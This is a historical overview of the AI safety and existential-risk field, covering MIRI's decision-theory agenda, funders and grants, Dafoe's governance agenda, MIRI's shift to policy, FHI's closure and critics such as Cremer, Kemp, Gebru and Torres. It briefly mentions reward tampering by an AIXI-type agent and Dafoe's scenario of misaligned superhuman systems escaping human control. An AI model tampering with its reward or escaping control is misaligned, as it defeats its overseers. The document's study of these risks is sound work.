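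A stated preference is also weak evidence of what a model would do when something is at stake. In one informal test, Anthropic's Claude Fable took both boxes under the ordinary wording of Newcomb's problem but only one when told to ignore what philosophers think. Its first answer may have been deference to experts.

### What came from the agenda and what is older

Of these papers, Oesterheld's draws the most on MIRI's 2014 agenda. He cites it when he argues that the dispute between decision theories affects how people should build AI. He takes the type of agent he studies from Christiano, who had attended MIRI's first workshop. The paper on reward tampering, which Hutter co-wrote, also addresses the concern in the agenda about AIXI and its reward channel.

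Most of the other work would probably exist without MIRI. Spohn argued against assigning probabilities to one's own acts in 1977, and Price published an attack on CDT in 1986. Kundu and colleagues trace the idea of cooperating with similar players to Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality" of 1985, and compare it with older remedies such as contracts, reputation and repeated play. They mention FDT only in a footnote on logically linked actions. But philosophers now treat MIRI's work as part of their literature. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) cites "Cheating Death in Damascus" alongside much older papers on Newcomb's problem, then compares CDT, EDT and a third theory by an explicit measure of performance.

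The agenda's hardest question about decision theory has received less attention. Soares and Fallenstein asked what a program should assume about another program that shares part of its reasoning. Oesterheld excludes such logical connections from his model, though he expects his results to extend to them. Kundu and colleagues represent these connections by the number b. Their experiments show that a measured similarity score can be far from the probability that two systems will make the same choice.

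## Institutes, funders and critics as the field grew

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which helped to run the first workshop on decision theory and AI, was about a year old at the time. Work on AI safety was expanding quickly. In 2014 MIRI and FHI accounted for nearly all the spending on it, about $1.8 million. The combined budgets of everyone involved, some of them guesses, came to $3.3 million for 2015, $6.5 million for 2016 and a planned $10 million for 2017. FLI's grants and new safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI contributed to this growth.

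### Two university centres

The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, gave Cambridge £10 million for the centre in late 2015. According to the University of Cambridge's *The future of intelligence*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the executive director of CSER, helped develop the proposal. He wanted the new centre to build on CSER's research on high-level AI, but also to cover subjects such as autonomous weapons and different kinds of intelligence. Huw Price directed it until October 2021. Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley were partners, and the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) lists FHI as a participant. The centre therefore came directly out of the existing institutes, but its remit was so wide that only part of the £10 million can be counted as funding for research on existential risk.

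The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened at Berkeley in August 2016 under Stuart Russell, with $5,555,550 over five years from Open Philanthropy. In *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, Open Philanthropy justified the grant by arguing that a well-funded centre at a major university would make it easier for researchers to enter the subject and would help to establish it as a normal part of machine learning. It also knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was as focused on the risks as Russell.

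Russell already had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. Most of this was already committed, and Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a centre without substantial new money. That is better evidence of a grant's effect than exists for most of FLI's projects, though it comes from the funder. To check its judgement later, the funder also recorded a forecast, giving a 50% chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with one or more of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. In 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $11,955,246 over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. This was more than twice the earlier annual amount.

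### A research agenda for governance

The agendas of 2014 and 2016 were about how to build safe AI. In a later agenda, *AI Governance*, Allan Dafoe (2018), a political scientist at FHI, asks how to make it likely that the people who build and use AI have the incentives, time, training and support to act for the benefit of humanity.

He starts from a scenario in which a leading AI company concludes that, with a big push, it could develop superhuman abilities in 6 to 24 months, perhaps in cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research. Nobody knows which ability will come first or how hard it will be to make the system safe. He asks what the company should do and what governments should have prepared.

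Dafoe describes four ways that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe:

- Lasting totalitarianism: surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could free rulers from depending on the public.
- War between great powers: a country might attack first because it fears a rival's new weapons, or a crisis might escalate faster than people can manage.
- Misaligned superhuman systems: this is the danger that Bostrom and MIRI had emphasised, and a race between companies or countries would make it worse because safety work takes time.
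- Erosion of values through competition: everyone might have to keep giving up what they care about in order to stay competitive.

Only the third requires a machine to escape human control, so someone who rejected Omohundro's argument about drives could still accept most of Dafoe's case.

Dafoe divides the research into three clusters. The first, on the technical landscape, covers what AI will be able to do, how to measure and forecast its progress, and how hard safety is. The second covers politics, including unemployment, public opinion and arms races. The third covers the institutions people would ideally want. Unlike MIRI, which left out any problem that failed its four conditions, Dafoe deliberately gives no strong advice on what to do first. This made the agenda a useful guide for newcomers with different skills, but it also makes its success hard to judge.

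The agenda soon had the backing of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which Dafoe directed within FHI. In its annual report for 2018, GovAI reported having five full-time researchers and more than ten publications. The best publicised was a report on malicious uses of AI, which over 50 news outlets covered. GovAI later became independent of Oxford. At least one course on AI governance has used Dafoe's sections on *International Security and AI Ideal Governance* in its fourth week.

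In the acknowledgements of his agenda, Dafoe thanks Dario Amodei, Jan Leike, Chris Olah and Helen Toner, among many others, for their ideas and comments. Some of them later held influential positions in AI companies. They may have influenced Dafoe more than he influenced them, so the acknowledgements don't show that his agenda influenced those companies.

### MIRI turns from research to politics

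In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort from the 2014 agenda to a new programme that involved more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the new programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. Malo Bourgon, who became MIRI's chief executive in 2023, quotes this assessment in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* and explains what followed.

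MIRI spent two years looking for better plans without finding one it believed in. Then ChatGPT appeared, and politicians and the public took warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. At a US Senate forum in 2023, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking those present, including Bourgon, for their probability of a doomsday scenario. Bourgon says MIRI changed strategy because it had less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and more hope of persuading people, and does not cite the reviewers' 2016 criticism as a reason.

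MIRI's new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. If governments would not accept that yet, MIRI wanted them at least to build the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later. By May 2024, MIRI (2024) said that policy, communications and governance research were higher priorities than alignment research.

One of Bourgon's colleagues disagreed in a footnote to the update, arguing that research was what MIRI did best and that solid technical arguments would do more to convince government advisers and AI companies than philosophical arguments addressed to the public. The dissent raises a fair question about the new strategy, because MIRI's failure to find a method is evidence that its own approach was hard but much weaker evidence about approaches it had never tried. Soares and Yudkowsky would answer that most other researchers avoid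 the central difficulties.

In September 2025 the two men published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the New York Times non-fiction list. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and planned a budget of around $8 million for 2026. The largest share, $3.2 million, was for outreach. Another $2.3 million was for research, mostly on governance, and MIRI described its remaining in-house alignment research as a small amount. Its governance team wrote a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, developed the draft into a proposal that would halt dangerous advances but leave people free to use existing safe systems. In June 2026 MIRI (2026) announced six new papers by the team for a workshop at the ICML conference.

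MIRI reports that several members of the US Congress said the book had affected their thinking, but says it is too early to know whether this will lead to action.

### The end of the Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on 16 April 2024. On its website, it blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in Oxford's philosophy faculty. From 2020 the faculty had stopped FHI from raising funds and hiring, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Oxford said, less specifically, that it had considered "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and decided to close the institute, whose contribution it called important. Bostrom told Tom Ough, who wrote a history of FHI for Asterisk, that the university had cited a lack of capacity to manage the institute.

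Ough's interviews suggest that the faculty wanted well-cited papers in leading journals, while FHI wanted ideas that might improve the world. FHI also hired many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Its staff found the administration so slow that they invented a unit of effort called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing the 308 emails it had taken to receive one small grant. In 2020 a donor offered to pay for worldwide forecasts of the second wave of Covid, but FHI could not expand its project because accepting the money and hiring outside programmers would have been too difficult.

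But FHI was also a difficult partner. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked there before moving to Cambridge, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned as head of its programme for young researchers in 2021, he told Bostrom that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg partly agreed in FHI's final report, which he warned would be neither unbiased nor complete. He thought preventing the closure might have required more effort on university politics, as The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* reports.

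Many people at the time suspected that FHI closed because of an email Bostrom had written in 1996, at age 23, claiming that black people were less intelligent than white people. In January 2023 he learned that a critic was about to publish the email, and he published it himself with an apology. The university suspended him, investigated, and concluded in August that he did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere. Bostrom says the university told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure, and Oxford has not contradicted him. The email cannot have caused the freeze, which began more than two years before it became public. It may still have made a rescue harder, because FHI had no access to its director for seven months while its future was in doubt.

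These accounts describe the closure as the result of a quarrel over money, staff and rules, which FHI lost because the faculty controlled all three. None of them describes it as a judgement that research on existential risk was worthless.

### Where the people went

Several people from the early programmes moved into much more powerful organisations.

| Person | Early role | Later positions |
|---|---|---|
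| Jan Leike | Researcher at FHI | Head of alignment at OpenAI, then Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | Led one of FLI's 2015 projects | OpenAI, then head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute |
| Allan Dafoe | Wrote the governance agenda | Google DeepMind |
| Jade Leung | Project manager at GovAI | OpenAI, then chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Led one of FLI's 2015 projects | Professor at Berkeley |
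| Toby Ord | Senior researcher at FHI | AI governance at the Oxford Martin School |
| Stuart Armstrong | Researcher at FHI | Co-founder of an AI safety company |

These careers show that companies and governments wanted the people whom the early institutes had attracted or trained, but not that the institutes' ideas shaped their later work. Asterisk, for example, points out that Leike helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback "after a period at FHI". But he developed the method with colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI, using techniques from machine learning, and it has little in common with the mathematics of MIRI's 2014 agenda. His time at FHI may have affected which problems he chose, but establishing that would require evidence such as his own account of why he chose them.

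No reliable count of the researchers exists, partly because people disagree about who belongs to the field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) collected papers by roughly 20,700 authors, of whom 4,564 had contributed to more than one. This is far more than the few dozen people in the field in 2014, but it includes people who work on bias, privacy or the reliability of ordinary software, so it is a poor guide to how many study existential risk.

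### What the sociologists found

Political scientists use "epistemic community" for a network of experts whose recognised knowledge gives them authority over a policy area. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applied the idea to AI researchers in general. It predicted that they would remain influential because they had access to top decision-makers and because their subject was technical and provided respected quantitative data.

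Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied a much smaller group, the people who work on AI safety because they fear a catastrophe. In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), they trace three ideas that brought this group together: effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety itself. They then examine four ways in which the group develops and spreads its ideas:

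- online communities, including web forums and career advice
- forecasts about AI
- research papers
- competitions with cash prizes

Ahmed and colleagues drew largely on the group's own forums, forecasting platforms and competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a summary of the results, reports that they found close personal networks, a shared vocabulary and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. They also thought the group had a large influence on policy for its size and might come to think too much alike. Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP) adds, in its announcement of a talk by Ahmed, that members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, and that this ensures they continue to be heard.

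This fits much of the early history, in which the same people often appear as donors, reviewers, grantees and authors. In 2015, for example, Tallinn paid for a conference whose participants helped set FLI's grant priorities, and several of them then received grants. But Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so their study can't show that this one is unusually insular. Most young fields are small, and their members tend to know each other. The study also describes how beliefs spread, which doesn't bear directly on whether they are true.

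Some later writers have claimed more than the evidence supports. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites the study when it claims that this culture drives much of today's research and policymaking. Ahmed and colleagues documented channels through which the group could influence policy. Showing that it did would require tracing a particular law or decision back through those channels.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the more practical criticism that researchers who built their own intellectual world outside the universities escaped academic bureaucracy but perhaps also lost some of academia's strengths. The most obvious is peer review, since much of the work on decision theory and alignment first appeared on forums where anyone could comment but no expert had to. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code of practice requiring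 researchers to publish their materials and let outsiders verify their claims. Such openness has worked before, when Grace found the mistake about experts in Armstrong and Sotala's paper because they had made their data public. But she belonged to the same community, and the mistake took four years to find.

### Dependence on a few donors

The largest gifts to the early institutes came from a handful of people and foundations.

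| Date | Recipient | Donor | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | FLI, for research grants | Elon Musk | $10 million |
| 2015 | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Leverhulme Trust | £10 million |
| 2016 | CHAI | Open Philanthropy | $5.6 million |
| 2018 | FHI | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million |
| 2021 | CHAI | Open Philanthropy | $12.0 million |
| 2026 | MIRI | Dustin Moskovitz | $10 million |

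Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is also the main source of Open Philanthropy's money. His gift to MIRI shows how much a single donor can matter. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million in the appeal of December 2025, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances, added $1.6 million. MIRI was still well short of its $6 million target. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Moskovitz gave $10 million, over 60% of the $16.3 million total. That total was also more than the whole field had planned to spend in 2017.

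Critics worry that researchers will avoid conclusions their donors dislike. Different donors may also make the same mistakes. When Open Philanthropy considered a small grant to FLI in 2016, it expected that FLI could probably raise the money from other donors, who would largely have "similar values and priorities". Open Philanthropy found this reassuring, but it is a concern for someone who wants the field to test its assumptions. Depending on a few rich people is also financially risky. Several institutes were hoping for money from Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist, when his business collapsed in a fraud in late 2022.

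Defenders of the donors can point out that they have not demanded agreement. Open Philanthropy supported MIRI while doubting its research, and the Leverhulme Trust and DARPA had no ties to effective altruism. Few others were funding this work in 2015, as FLI had explained when it asked for proposals that government agencies would probably reject. These are good answers to the accusation that donors bought particular conclusions, but researchers still have an incentive to guess what a donor would like. Many safety researchers now work for AI companies, where they depend less on philanthropists but have a new reason to be careful about what they conclude.

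### Criticism of the methods and the ideology

The best-known criticism from inside the field came from Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at FHI and CSER. In their 2021 paper "Democratising Risk", they argued that the dominant approach to existential risk mixes two questions. One is how humanity might suffer a catastrophe, which researchers can study with ordinary risk analysis. The other is how bad it would be to lose a vast and technologically advanced future, which depends on moral views that few people share. They wanted the field to separate these questions, define its terms more precisely, recruit a wider range of people and give the public a say in its recommendations. They were particularly worried that fear of extinction could justify extreme measures, such as global surveillance.

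Their complaint about definitions is easy to support, because people can disagree about what counts as a permanent loss of potential. The AI Impacts surveys had the same problem when they combined extinction with other disasters in one question. The complaint that the field ignores risk analysis is less fair in the case of AI. Barrett and Baum had used fault trees five years earlier and found that a lack of data limited them more than a lack of method.

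Cremer and Kemp also wrote that they had lost friends and collaborators over the paper, partly because some people feared that donors would stop supporting them and their institutes. Their account is evidence that dependence on a few donors can discourage criticism even if no donor makes a threat. They still published the paper, and their argument became widely known within the field.

In 2024, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the social harms of AI, and Émile Torres, the philosopher and former longtermist who had found Bostrom's email, attacked the field's ideas more fundamentally. They grouped seven overlapping movements, from transhumanism to effective altruism and longtermism, under the acronym TESCREAL. They argued that these movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics and now motivate both the companies racing to build artificial general intelligence and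 many of the people who warn against it. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), these and similar critics argue that the field's ties to effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism made its members too alike and excluded outsiders.

The historical part of Gebru and Torres's argument has some basis. Bostrom and Sandberg were both active in the Extropians, a transhumanist group, and MIRI began in 2000 as an attempt to create superintelligence as fast as possible, because Yudkowsky then assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He changed his mind within about three years. But a belief's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Omohundro's argument about drives is no weaker or stronger because transhumanists liked it, and the median machine-learning researcher, who gives extinction or a similar disaster a 5% chance, has probably never belonged to any of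 the seven movements. Gebru and Torres also recommend that engineers build limited systems for defined purposes, which they can test properly, rather than a machine that does everything. MIRI would agree with much of that, since it wants to halt the race to superintelligence but keep existing applications.

### Did distant risks displace present harms?

Critics often charge that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions, surveillance and false information. If people's concern is limited, more worry about one danger should leave less for others.

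Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in three survey experiments published in 2025. They showed 10,800 people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. In every case, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. The AI Impacts surveys found that researchers ranked these concerns similarly.

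This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge. However, reading a headline takes little time and no money, whereas a foundation that gives $12 million to CHAI can't give the same money to a group that studies biased hiring software. A parliamentary committee also has a limited number of hearings. Whether existential risk displaced other subjects in funding and hearings depends on how the money and time would otherwise have been used, which the experiments don't measure. Open Philanthropy chose AI risk as one of several global catastrophic risks, so without CHAI it might well have spent the money on pandemics.

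The charge also rests on the assumption that the two subjects compete, and whether they do depends partly on how people define them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine the simple view that any research aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. On that view, a study of biased hiring software belongs to the field as much as a study of AI shutdown does. They argue that many safety researchers and organisations talk as though work like the hiring study fell outside it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* found the same division in co-authorship, with safety and ethics researchers mostly writing papers with people from their own side.

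*Studying People to Study AI* cites Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's classification of relations between the two sides: open confrontation, ignoring each other, working separately in peace, and critical attempts to build bridges. It also reports that the safety field has broadened in response to its critics, for example by taking up governance and the safety of whole systems. Criticism explains only part of this change, because FLI's 2015 research priorities already covered unemployment, privacy and autonomous weapons, and Dafoe's 2018 agenda added inequality and surveillance, years before Ahmed, Gebru and Torres published their criticism.
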